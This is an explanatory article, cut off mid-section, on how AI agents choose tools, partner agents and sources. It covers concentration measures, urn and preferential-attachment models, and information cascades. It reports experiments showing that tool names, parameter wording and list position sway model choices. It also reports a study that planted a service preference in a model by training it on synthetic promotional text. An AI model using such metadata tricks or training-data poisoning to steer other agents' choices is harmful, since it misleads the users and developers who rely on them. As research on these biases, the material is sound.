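# Rich-get-richer dynamics when AI agents choose which agents and tools to rely on

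## How AI agents choose tools, partners and sources

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It reads a request, calls a tool (an outside service or program), reads the result and works out what to do next. For most jobs it depends on things other people built, which may include tools, software packages for the code it writes, web pages to draw on, or other agents to take over part of the work. Often several options would work, and the agent picks one without asking anyone.

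Social scientists have long studied cumulative advantage, or "the rich get richer", in markets where each choice of an option makes it more likely to be chosen again. If AI agents favour popular options and their choices make those options more popular, they could come to rely on a few options for reasons that have little to do with quality. Whether this happens depends on how the agents choose.

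Agents can choose from many public tools. *How are AI Agents used?*, a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. In about a year, the number of public tools grew from roughly 5,000 to that figure, and downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. All these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which applications offer tools to language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, from a single weather lookup to dozens of functions for an email account. The host, which is the application the user talks to, connects to each server and passes messages between it and the model.

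### One choice, step by step

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) experimented with user requests such as asking an assistant to email Kevin that a delivery should arrive on Thursday, and traced the route each one took.

Before the request arrives, the host gets a list of tools from every connected server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts (here a recipient, a subject and a body). If there are only a few tools, the host puts all their definitions into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers.

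Loading every tool's definition into the model's context stops working when there are many tools. According to *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a search built into its products, the definitions from a typical five-server setup take up about 55,000 tokens (fragments of words), and Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. With the search, a developer can register up to 10,000 tools and keep them out of the context. The model writes a query, and the search compares it with the tools' names, descriptions and inputs and returns at most five matches by default. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test environment with more than 18,000 tools, instead converts the query and every tool definition into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then returns the tools whose numbers are closest to the query's.

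This search can exclude most of the available tools before the model reads anything about them. Li and colleagues examined records of 367,174 tools from five public catalogues and found 169 named send_email in the email category alone. If one host offered all 169, a search that returned five would drop the other 164.

The model then reads the definitions of the shortlisted tools and picks one. Each definition contains a server name, a tool name, a description and a parameter schema. The model cannot inspect the code behind a tool, so it can distinguish two email tools that do the same job only by how their developers wrote these definitions. Small differences in the definitions can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues renamed one input from "to" to "recipient_id", the five models in their experiment chose the renamed tool over an otherwise identical rival in only 1 to 10% of trials.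 Position in the list also matters. When two tools for placing orders differed only in name, all five models chose whichever was listed first in 92 to 100% of trials. Whoever orders the list therefore has considerable influence over choices between nearly identical tools.

After the model picks a tool, it fills in the inputs and the host sends the call. A sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the current version includes a tool name ("search"), an argument ("otters") and the name of the calling application. The server runs the tool and sends the result back through the host.

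The call also leaves a record, though mostly a private one. The Model Context Protocol specification advises applications to log tool usage for audit purposes, and a server's operator may keep records too. The public sees coarser figures, such as download counts or a catalogue's tally of connections. If a developer installs an email server once and then runs an agent that calls it ten thousand times, the public download count goes up by one. A feedback loop that runs through downloads therefore need not run through calls, and vice versa.

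Coding agents leave more reliable public evidence of their choices. According to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), a software project lists the packages it uses in a manifest file, and its build tools fetch them from a registry. Each later installation of the project can fetch the package again, so one decision by an agent may produce many downloads.

### Where popularity can enter

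A popularity signal is anything that shows how often others have chosen an option, such as a count, a rating total or a place in a ranked list. MCP's tool definition has no field for one. Its fields cover a tool's name, title, description, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations about its behaviour. An agent that works from a fixed set of connected servers will therefore usually see no counts, unless a developer includes user numbers in the free-text description.

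Usage counts appear in the catalogues where people (and some agents) look for new servers. The official MCP Registry keeps its entries "deliberately unopinionated", according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, and leaves ratings to the marketplaces that copy from it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* includes a sample marketplace entry with a user rating of 4.5 and a download count of 12,345. Anthropic also runs a catalogue. Its documentation, *MCP Subregistry Server*, says a catalogue may add usage statistics, but the sample entry there has none.

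Smithery, an MCP marketplace, shows agents how popular each server is. Every result from a search of Smithery's *Registry* includes the total number of connections to that server. Smithery's *MCP Servers*, a plain-text version of the catalogue that an agent can read as easily as a person can, lists the number beside each server's name. The catalogue's first page was not sorted by connections. Exa Search was listed first with 57,173, while Polymarket's server, which had the most connections on the page at 74,994, was eighteenth.

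Popularity can also influence an agent's choice through search ranking. Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026) point out in *SSR* that MCP does not prescribe how a large catalogue should rank its entries, so each operator decides. The searches that Anthropic and *TheMCPCompany* describe match text and ignore usage. If an operator added download counts to the ranking, popular tools would make the shortlist more often, and the model could not tell that the counts had been used. If the counts also appeared next to the options, popularity would affect both which tools the model considers and how it judges them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) built this possibility into their experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

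Anthropic advises developers to keep their three to five most frequently used tools permanently in the context so that Claude can call them without a search. This saves time, but it is also a small rich-get-richer mechanism, since frequently used tools stay in the context and are probably used more as a result. The tools that benefit need not be popular elsewhere, because the advice is based on each developer's own usage.

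The slowest route is through training data. A model that saw one weather service thousands of times in training may favour it even when it is shown no usage counts. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested an artificial version of this by continuing to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens full of one service's metadata, and the model's preference for that provider grew. Such a preference is fixed during the life of one model, because other agents' choices don't alter it. Over successive models it could become a feedback loop, if text and code written by agents enter the next model's training data. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) conjectures that this could happen with programming libraries, but its experiments did not measure it.

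### Partner agents and sources

Agents that look for other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) read Agent Cards. Each agent publishes a card, which is a file with its identity, its address, the login it requires and the tasks it can perform. Google published A2A in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, says more than 150 organisations support it. The 2025 A2A guide to discovery lists no popularity count among a card's typical contents. It describes three ways to find a card: at a fixed address on the provider's own website, in a curated registry, or in settings that a developer wrote by hand. Agents that are unfamiliar to the one searching compete mainly in registries, because in the other two cases someone has already decided where to look.

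A large registry needs a shortlist for the same reason that a large tool catalogue does. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues ranked agent cards by the words they shared with the request, giving rarer words more weight, and passed at most ten to the model. *From Intent to Execution* (2026) describes a registry that also lists each agent's accuracy, speed and cost, so the choice can be based on something closer to quality. There is no public record of which agents call which. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, contrast this with the web, where anyone can count the links between pages. They propose that agents report summaries of their calls, and that an index then rank every agent by a mixture of usage and competence. The lack of a record currently limits how much an agent's popularity can bring it further use. Their scheme would supply that record, but the competence scores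 would help offset the advantage of being popular.

Web pages have long had a public popularity signal in the hyperlinks pointing to them. PageRank, the link-counting method that Krishanamachari and Rajesh take as their model, used these links to score pages. When an agent searches the web through an engine of this type, the scores affect its results whether or not it sees them. Factors unrelated to popularity also influence which sources are cited. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that Wenxin, an AI search service from the Chinese company Baidu, gave 24.4% of its citations to domains that Baidu owns or is closely tied to, 13.7 times the share those domains received on other platforms.

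A model's choice of source is visible only when its answer includes a citation. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found no cited website in 82% of responses from Grok, xAI's model, while *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* recorded a citation rate of 100% for Grok less than a year later. Such differences in product settings can create or break a feedback loop without changing which sources the model tends to choose.

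### Measuring concentration

Take a catalogue of five weather tools that received 100 calls between them in one day. The numbers are invented.

| Tool | Calls | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| B | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| D | 6 | 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| E | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 0.4152 |

The simplest measure is the share of calls that go to the top few tools, which here is 80% for the top two. This figure is easy to understand, but it would be the same if A and B had 40 calls each.

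The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.4152. This is the chance that two calls drawn at random with replacement went to the same tool. With five tools, the index runs from 0.2, when all have equal shares, to 1, when one tool gets every call. Its inverse is about 2.4, so the catalogue is as concentrated as one with about 2.4 equally used tools.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing every tool with every other. With $x_i$ for the calls that tool $i$ received, $n$ for the number of tools and $\bar{x}$ for the average,

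$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}.$$

The differences across the ten pairs of tools sum to 252. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 504, and the denominator is 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0.504. With five tools, it can range from 0 (perfect equality) to 0.8.

These measures can disagree. Adding five more tools that nobody calls leaves the top-two share and the Herfindahl index unchanged but raises the Gini coefficient to 0.752, so a catalogue full of abandoned tools will almost always have a high Gini coefficient. The measures also disagree in real data. For AI search, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the 25 most-cited domains took 31.6% of Perplexity's citations and 29.9% of ChatGPT's, yet ChatGPT had the higher Gini coefficient, 0.648 against 0.563. The top shares are a more direct guide to how much work stops when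 a leading tool breaks.

All three numbers would be the same if tool C had received the 60 calls and tool A the 10, so they cannot be used to tell whether a tool leads because of its quality or by luck. That requires an independent measure of quality, or several runs of the same market from the same start.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting harmful rich-get-richer dynamics among AI agents needs all of the following:

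1. Agents receive popularity signals when they choose.
2. They follow those signals further than quality warrants.
3. Their choices feed the signals that later agents receive.
4. Nothing offsets the loop.
5. The resulting reliance makes many agents fail together.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. An agent that picks from a plain MCP tool list may receive no popularity signal. An agent that sees a user count may be right to follow it. If earlier users tried a tool and kept it, their number is evidence of quality, and a newcomer who copies them could do better than one who trusts the descriptions. So the evidence has to show that agents respond too much to counts, not just that they respond, compared with how they choose when counts are hidden and with how good the options are.

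Agents can follow popularity closely without creating a feedback loop. If a catalogue's numbers come mostly from people installing servers, and the agents' own calls are recorded in private logs, then people's habits influence the agents, but the agents' choices do not reinforce themselves. Even where a feedback loop exists, other forces may outweigh it. Agents may abandon tools that return errors or charge too much, and different models may prefer different tools. An early lead can also fade if past popularity only weakly raises an option's chance of being chosen.

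Of the five premises, shared failure depends least on the others. Heavy reliance on one tool may do little damage if agents can switch to another within seconds, and reliance can also be dangerous without a popularity loop. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models chose papers to cite from random panels with the citation counts hidden, and they still converged on the same narrow set. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), 80% of agents' selections fell on an average of 13.2 papers when they had information about one another's choices, against 22.6 when they chose independently, though the overall ranking of papers hardly changed. Hiding the counts could undo the narrowing that popularity added, but it would not remove the favourites the agents already shared.

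## How early popularity turns into lasting advantage

Researchers in several fields described rich-get-richer processes long before AI agents existed. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that very uneven distributions, such as the sizes of cities, arise when newcomers join groups in proportion to the groups' size. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which he called the Matthew effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Derek de Solla Price explained the uneven citation of scientific papers in 1976 in much the way Simon had explained cities, and called the process cumulative advantage. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that web pages gain links in the same way. They called this preferential attachment, which is cumulative advantage in a network.

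Merton was describing how people judge one another. The other accounts need only a rule based on counts, which is enough to show how far an option can get by luck alone.

### Two equal tools

The simplest rule is the Pólya urn, which starts with one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

Two equally good tools, A and B, can take the place of the balls. Each starts with one recorded use, and every new agent picks a tool with probability equal to that tool's share of past uses. The first agent is equally likely to pick either. If it picks A, then A has two of the three recorded uses, so the next agent picks A with probability 2/3.

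The sequence AAB has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. ABA and BAA have the same probability because the order of the choices doesn't matter, so A has a 1/4 chance of getting exactly two of the three choices. The chance of AAA is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. By symmetry, A has a 1/4 chance of getting exactly one choice and a 1/4 chance of getting none. More generally, after $n$ choices, every possible number of picks for A, from 0 to $n$, has probability $1/(n+1)$.

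In the long run, A's share of uses settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A has a one in four chance of ending with at least three quarters of all uses, and so does B. There is therefore an even chance that one of the two tools ends up with at least three quarters of the market, even though they are identical.

Early choices matter most because each one is a large part of the total. The tenth choice can move A's share by several percentage points, while the ten-thousandth can move it by at most a hundredth of a point. The starting counts matter for the same reason. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the standard result that the long-run shares follow a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. If both tools start with ten uses instead of one, the chance that either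 finishes with three quarters or more of all uses drops from 50% to about 2%.

The urn's sequences of choices can also arise without feedback. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) points out that exactly the same sequences result if a number between 0 and 1 is drawn once at random and every agent picks A with that probability, ignoring all other agents. Agents in this second process have a fixed preference and don't influence each other, but no statistical test on a single history can distinguish it from the urn. To detect feedback in real data, a researcher has to rerun the market from the same start or change the counts that agents see.

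### When popularity counts for more or less

Agents may respond to popularity more or less steeply than in the urn, and tools differ in quality. Both possibilities fit into one formula. If option $i$ has quality $q_i$ and $n_i$ past choices, the chance that the next agent picks it is

$$P(i) = \frac{q_i\, n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j q_j\, n_j^{\alpha}}.$$

The feedback exponent α sets how steeply a tool's chance of being chosen rises with its past uses. At α = 0, agents ignore popularity. At α = 1, with equal qualities, the formula gives the Pólya urn. At α = 2, a tool with twice as many past uses as another of equal quality is four times as likely to be chosen next.

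The exponent α depends on how agents copy. An agent that copies one randomly selected earlier user follows the urn exactly, so α = 1. Another rule, which Franchini's review traces to economic models of competing products, is for each newcomer to ask three earlier users and adopt whatever most of them use. If a tool has share $s$, the newcomer then adopts it with probability $3s^2 - 2s^3$. A tool with 60% of past uses gets 64.8% of new ones, almost exactly what the formula gives for α = 1.5. Asking just three users is therefore enough to make the leader's advantage grow faster than in the urn. An agent that always takes the most-used option has, in effect, an infinite exponent.

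To see where a market of two tools ends up, compare the ratio of past uses, $n_1/n_2$, with the odds that the next agent picks tool 1 over tool 2, which are $(q_1/q_2)(n_1/n_2)^\alpha$. If the odds are higher than the ratio, tool 1 gains share. If they are lower, it loses share. The market is in balance when the two are equal, which happens at

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \left(\frac{q_1}{q_2}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

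**Below 1.** When α is less than 1, the balance is stable. A tool that gets ahead of its balance point wins new choices at a lower rate than its current share, and so drifts back. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) proves for any number of options that the shares converge to values proportional to $q_i^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, whatever happened early on. This is self-correction, but the shares it leads to can be far more unequal than the qualities. For a tool that is 10% better than its only rival:

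| Feedback exponent α | Long-run split |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52 : 48 |
| 0.5 | 55 : 45 |
| 0.8 | 62 : 38 |
| 0.9 | 72 : 28 |
| 0.95 | 87 : 13 |

The "quality" in this formula is anything that affects choices without depending on the counts. In the trial-offer model, each option's quality is multiplied by the visibility of its place in the list. If α = 0.8 and the worse of the two tools is placed where agents notice it twice as often, its long-run share is about 95%. This result is the same in every run, regardless of early luck. Models respond strongly to list position and to the wording of a definition, so self-correction among AI agents could reliably lead to the wrong tool.

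Convergence to the balance point can also be slow. The distance from that point shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-(1-\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of choices. Halving the distance takes four times as many choices at α = 0.5 and 32 times as many at α = 0.8. The simulations in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* converged quickly with exponents below 1, but the formula implies that convergence is slow when the exponent is very close to 1. The effects of an early accident can therefore outlast the period of observation, even in a market that is correcting them.

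**At exactly 1**, equal tools settle at a random split, as in the urn. If one tool is better, its odds of winning the next choice always exceed the current ratio of its share to its rival's, so its share has no balance point below 100%. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that the better option's share tends to 100% with probability 1. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for a market that lists products in order of quality, and finds that the expected number of purchases never falls over time when customers can see past sales. Popularity helps here because it steers later customers towards the better product.

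When its advantage is small, the better tool takes over extremely slowly. With a 10% edge, its count grows as its rival's count to the power 1.1, so the ratio between them grows only as the rival's count to the power 0.1. Doubling that ratio takes about a thousand times as many uses. Over any realistic period, luck in the first few choices could matter more than a 10% difference in quality.

**When α is above 1**, the balance point still exists but becomes a tipping point. A tool just above it wins a larger share of new choices than it has of past uses, so its share keeps growing. At α = 1.5, a tool that is 10% worse than its rival will tend to take over once it has more than about 55% of past uses. At α = 1.1, it needs about 74%.

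Gottfried and Grosskinsky explain the outcome by giving each tool its own clock. The average wait for a tool's next use is $1/(q_i n_i^\alpha)$, so the waits get shorter as uses accumulate. When α is above 1, they shorten so fast that their sum is finite, and each tool would reach an unlimited number of uses in a finite time. From some point on, agents choose only the tool that gets there first, which can be any of them, including the worst.

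One tool can win the market very early. At α = 2, if two equally good tools start with one use each, the one the first agent picks has a 54% chance of being picked every time after that. In an older market, a modest lead is nearly decisive. At α = 1.5, a tool with 110 uses has about a 98% chance of taking the market when its equally good rival has 90.

However, the losing option can stay in use for a long time. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* shows that the chance of the losing option collecting more than $n$ uses falls only as $n^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At α = 1.5, raising $n$ a hundredfold cuts that chance by only a factor of ten. If two tools still share a market after many thousands of calls, the exponent might therefore be below 1, or one tool might still be taking over.

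### Inequality and unpredictability

A market can be very unequal without owing its shape to luck. Inequality describes how unevenly one run ends, which doesn't show whether another run with the same start would end differently. Unpredictability measures how much the runs differ. It is the difference between an option's shares in two runs with the same start, averaged over all options and pairs of runs.

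The following table applies both measures to long-run outcomes in markets of two tools, where the Gini coefficient can be at most 0.5.

| Market | Long-run outcome | Average Gini | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, one tool 10% better | 52 : 48 in every run | 0.02 | 0 |
| α = 0.9, one tool 10% better | 72 : 28 in every run | 0.22 | 0 |
| α = 1, equal tools, one use each | any split, all equally likely | 0.25 | 0.33 |
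| α = 2, equal tools, one use each | one tool takes all, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| α = 2, equal tools, 1,000 uses against 1 | the early leader takes all | 0.50 | about 0 |

The markets with α = 0.9 and α = 1 have almost the same inequality, but the better tool leads every time in the first, while chance determines the outcome in the second. As the last row shows, a predictable winner is not always the better tool.

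Borghesi and Bouchaud, in *Of Songs and Men*, used a different model and also found that inequality rises well before outcomes become unpredictable. Their choosers take an item when its general appeal, their own taste and a term for imitation together exceed a threshold. In a very large population, unpredictability is exactly zero until imitation passes a critical strength, and then starts to rise. With settings they fitted to the Music Lab, an experiment with song downloads, the critical strength was about 0.29, but the Gini coefficient had already risen from 0.22 to about 0.35 at a strength of 0.17. The change is less sharp in smaller populations, and in simulations with 700 choosers, runs differed somewhat even below the critical strength.

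Weak imitation can therefore widen gaps between options without making the outcome a matter of luck. A remedy meant to reduce the role of luck, such as giving newcomers a fair start, would do little in such a market.

### What new entrants change

The markets described so far had a fixed set of options, but catalogues of agent tools grow quickly, and a stream of new entrants changes the outcome.

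In the model of Barabási and Albert, one new node joins the network at each step and makes $m$ links to existing nodes. The chance that it links to a particular node is proportional to the number of links that node has, so α = 1. After $t$ steps the network has about $mt$ links and $2mt$ link-ends. A node with $k$ links therefore gains, on average, $m \times k/(2mt) = k/(2t)$ new ones per step. The solution for a node that joined at step $t_i$ is

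$$k_i(t) = m\sqrt{t/t_i}.$$

In a network of 10,000 nodes, the hundredth node to join has about ten times as many links as the newest. All nodes are equally good in this model, so the whole difference comes from age.

A node has more than $k$ links only if it joined before step $t m^2/k^2$, which is true of a fraction $m^2/k^2$ of all nodes. The fraction with exactly $k$ links is then roughly $2m^2/k^3$, which is a power law. A few nodes become hubs. One in a hundred has at least ten times the minimum number of links, and one in ten thousand has at least a hundred times.

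Even so, no hub dominates the network. The oldest nodes have on the order of $m\sqrt{t}$ links out of $2mt$ link-ends, so each one's share shrinks as the network grows, to about half of one percent at 10,000 nodes. The number of users per tool can therefore follow a power law without any tool being indispensable.

When the exponent α is below 1, the hubs are smaller and the distribution is no longer a power law. When α is above 1, a few nodes end up connected to nearly all the others, but if it is only slightly above 1, the distribution can look like a power law for a long time before this concentration becomes visible. Current counts are therefore weak evidence of where a network is heading.

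In Price's version for citations, a paper's chance of being cited is proportional to its past citations plus one. Without the added one, a new paper could never get its first citation. A new tool in a catalogue has the same problem when it has no installations, so its first users have to come through something other than popularity, such as a text search or an announcement. Later versions of the network model also give each node a fitness that multiplies its chance of gaining links, so a newer node with high fitness can overtake older ones.

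### Brakes on the feedback

Several forces can hold back a leader, and the formula gives a sense of how strong they would have to be.

Congestion can weaken the advantage of being popular. If a popular tool becomes slow or hits its usage limits, it loses appeal as its share grows. Suppose congestion divides the tool's appeal by its share raised to the power γ. The market then behaves as if the feedback exponent were α − γ. With α = 1.3 and γ = 0.5, the effective exponent is 0.8, and the market settles into a stable split instead of a takeover. Congestion matters more for services that run on servers, which slow down when overloaded, than for software packages, which work equally well however many people download them.

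Price can limit a leader's advantage. Borghesi and Bouchaud's general model allows for negative influence between choosers, for example when one agent's purchase raises the price for the next. But price can also add to the leader's advantage, since Gottfried and Grosskinsky point out that a product with many customers may become cheaper to make and bring in more money for development. Whether price slows or speeds up concentration in a market for agent tools depends on whether large providers use their scale to charge more or less.

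Ageing of counts means that old uses stop counting. For example, an established tool might have a million uses in total and 10,000 in the past week, while a newcomer has 5,000, all in the past week. At α = 1 and equal quality, the newcomer has a 0.5% chance of being chosen next if the catalogue shows all-time totals, and a 33% chance if it shows weekly totals. Ageing reduces the influence of the market's early history, but chance still matters. If agents copy only recent choices, a tool left with no recent uses after a run of bad luck will never be picked again, and one of two equal tools will eventually drop out this way.

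Random exploration prevents this. Say that a fraction ε of choices are random picks and the rest follow the formula. With two equal tools, a small lead of $x$ in one tool's share becomes a lead of about $\alpha x$ among the followers and no lead among the explorers, or $\alpha(1-\varepsilon)x$ overall. The lead fades if

$$\alpha(1-\varepsilon) < 1.$$

Franchini derives the same condition for a model of wealth in which people receive some of each new unit as wages and the rest as returns on what they already own. Wages in that model have the same effect as random choices among tools. At α = 1.5, more than a third of all choices would have to be random to bring two equal tools back to an even split. Less exploration only limits the leading tool's share, which settles at about 93% when 10% of choices are random and 84% when 20% are. These are high rates for agents that are supposed to pick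 the best tool for a job, so exploration alone looks like an inefficient way to correct steep feedback. Mild feedback requires much less exploration, with 5% being enough at α = 1.05.

### Why following can be rational

All these models assume that choosers follow popularity, without giving a reason. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee published an explanation that doesn't require choosers to be lazy or to want what is fashionable. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch independently published it the same year and called the result an information cascade.

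Suppose one of two tools is better, but nobody knows which. People choose in turn. Each person runs a private test that identifies the better tool two times out of three, and sees what earlier people chose but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the person goes by their own test.

The first person follows their test. If the second person chooses the same tool, the third can work out that both tests favoured it. Even if the third person's own test favours the other tool, two of the three tests favour the first, so it is sensible to ignore their own test and join the others. The fourth person learns nothing new from that choice, because the third would have made it whatever their test showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also joins, as does everyone afterwards. If the first two people disagree, their tests cancel out and the third is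 in the same position as the first.

A cascade starts as soon as both people in a pair get the same test result. Both tests are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9, so one in five cascades settles on the worse tool. On average, it takes fewer than four people to start a cascade.

It makes sense for each person to copy, because copying lowers their chance of being wrong from a third to a fifth. But the group loses information, because the results of all the tests after the first few stay private. A thousand results taken together would almost certainly identify the better tool, yet the thousandth person is still wrong about a fifth of the time.

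A cascade breaks easily because the agreement of a thousand people rests on the results of two tests. Someone who ran three tests that all favoured the other tool would be right to switch to it. If people could see how well each tool had worked for earlier users, and not just how many had chosen it, the cascade would not last. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. AI agents that run the same model on the same tool description will tend to make the same error, so a hundred matching choices from them may contain little more information than one.

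### Lock-in

In a cascade, people learn nothing new from an option's popularity after the first few choices. Popularity can also make an option better. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an account of this literature, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

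Arthur's model has two groups of adopters who arrive in random order. One group prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but both also value the number of existing users. While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, everyone chooses their own favourite. A chance run of arrivals from one group eventually puts its technology so far ahead that the other group would also do better by adopting it. From then on, everyone makes the same choice, and the market is locked in. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, makes the same central point, that small events "are not always averaged away". Arthur concludes that nobody can predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, that the winner is not necessarily the efficient choice, and that standard taxes or subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

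Lock-in to a worse option can happen without luck. Suppose tool A is worth 10 to a new user plus 1 for every earlier user of A, and tool B is worth 5 plus 2 for every earlier user of B. The first user takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later user takes A too. The hundredth user gets 109 from A, but would have gotten 203 from B if everyone had taken it. Only the first few users could have started that, and they would have been worse off for it. Arthur adds that expectations can make matters worse, because people who foresee that others will choose A have another reason to choose it themselves.

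Economists were slow to accept the argument. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the original 1983 paper over six years. The argument later became the standard account of technology markets, where a product with many users attracts still more.

Tools for AI agents could well improve with use. A popular package gets more bug reports, documentation and worked examples, and a model trained on those examples may make fewer errors when it calls the package. An agent that picks the most-used package may therefore be choosing the one that works best for it today, even if a rival would have been better with the same number of users. This makes it harder to argue that agents follow popularity further than quality warrants. Published test results can end a cascade by supplying the information that was hidden when agents copied one another, but they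 would not end lock-in, because they would correctly show that the established tool works better now.

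## Concentration without popularity feedback

If a hundred agents each pick the same weather service without knowing what the others picked, that service gets the whole market without cumulative advantage. Shares can be very uneven because many models tend to prefer the same option, because one option is better or is the only one that fits the job, or because a company's models favour its own products.

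### Interchangeable services, uneven use

Blankenstein and colleagues measured how strongly models favour particular services when they have no earlier choices to copy. They sorted services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, into ten groups, each containing five services that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or turning addresses into map coordinates. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that any of the five could answer, and the researchers checked them by hand. Seven models then picked a service for every request. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. Each run started afresh, so no choice could influence a later one.

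To measure the leaning, they used the total variation distance between a model's choices and an even split. If a model gives service $i$ a share $p_i$ of its choices among $K$ services, the distance is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|p_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

The distance from an even split is the share of choices that would have to move to make it even. For five services with shares of 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4%, it is 0.40. The maximum with five services is 0.8, and a model that picked at random would still score about 0.04 over 500 choices. The researchers calculated the distance once for services and once for list positions, then averaged the two.

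| Model | Services | Positions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

Models mostly chose by list position when they had no clear favourite in a group of services. Shuffling the list for every request would cancel that effect, but not the preference for particular services. Among the services that looked up map coordinates, models picked some ten times as often as others.

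Five of the seven models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B) tended to favour the same services. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA had less in common with the rest. For a market, this similarity matters more than how strongly any one model prefers a service. Suppose five equally used models each send 60% of their calls to a favourite service and 10% to each of the other four. Every service gets 20% of the calls if the models all have different favourites, but a favourite shared by all five gets 60%.

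The scores measure how unevenly the models chose, and uneven choices are not always mistakes. The researchers checked that every service could answer every request, but not that all five were equally fast, accurate or cheap. An agent with good information might therefore have had reason to prefer one, but the models had little information of this kind. The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the requests. Even so, a linear model with seven features of the services explained only 14% of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's choices and 39% in ToolLLaMA's. When the researchers replaced names, descriptions and parameter texts with random characters, choices became more uneven, so the models did not choose at random even when they had almost no information about the services.

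### A preference planted in training

Some of these preferences may come from training data. Blankenstein and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write blog notes, how-to guides and similar documents that kept mentioning one language-detection service and repeating its description. They then continued to train Qwen3-8B on this text. The model picked the service in 0.6% of runs before the extra training, 12.2% after a third of the text and 12.8% at the end.

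Repeated exposure can therefore strengthen a preference, as a slow feedback loop through training data would require. But the exposure here was very concentrated, and the service's share still fell short of the 20% an even split would have given it. Almost all of the gain came early, so more of the same text would probably not have made it the leader. The experiment also covered just one service and one small model. If exposure were the main cause of the models' preferences, one might expect older services to lead, since people have had more time to write about them. In the three models with published correlations, older services had slightly smaller shares, though with only 50 services the difference could be due to chance.

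### What in a definition sways the choice

Li and colleagues tested newer models in August and September 2026 and changed one part of a tool's definition at a time. They gave five models 50 requests for each of five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub. The models chose among two, three or five tools that differed only in server name, tool name, description or parameter schema. A statistical model separated the effect of each change from the effect of list position:

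$$P(\text{tool } i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, $\beta$ is the effect of that difference, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of being in position $i$.

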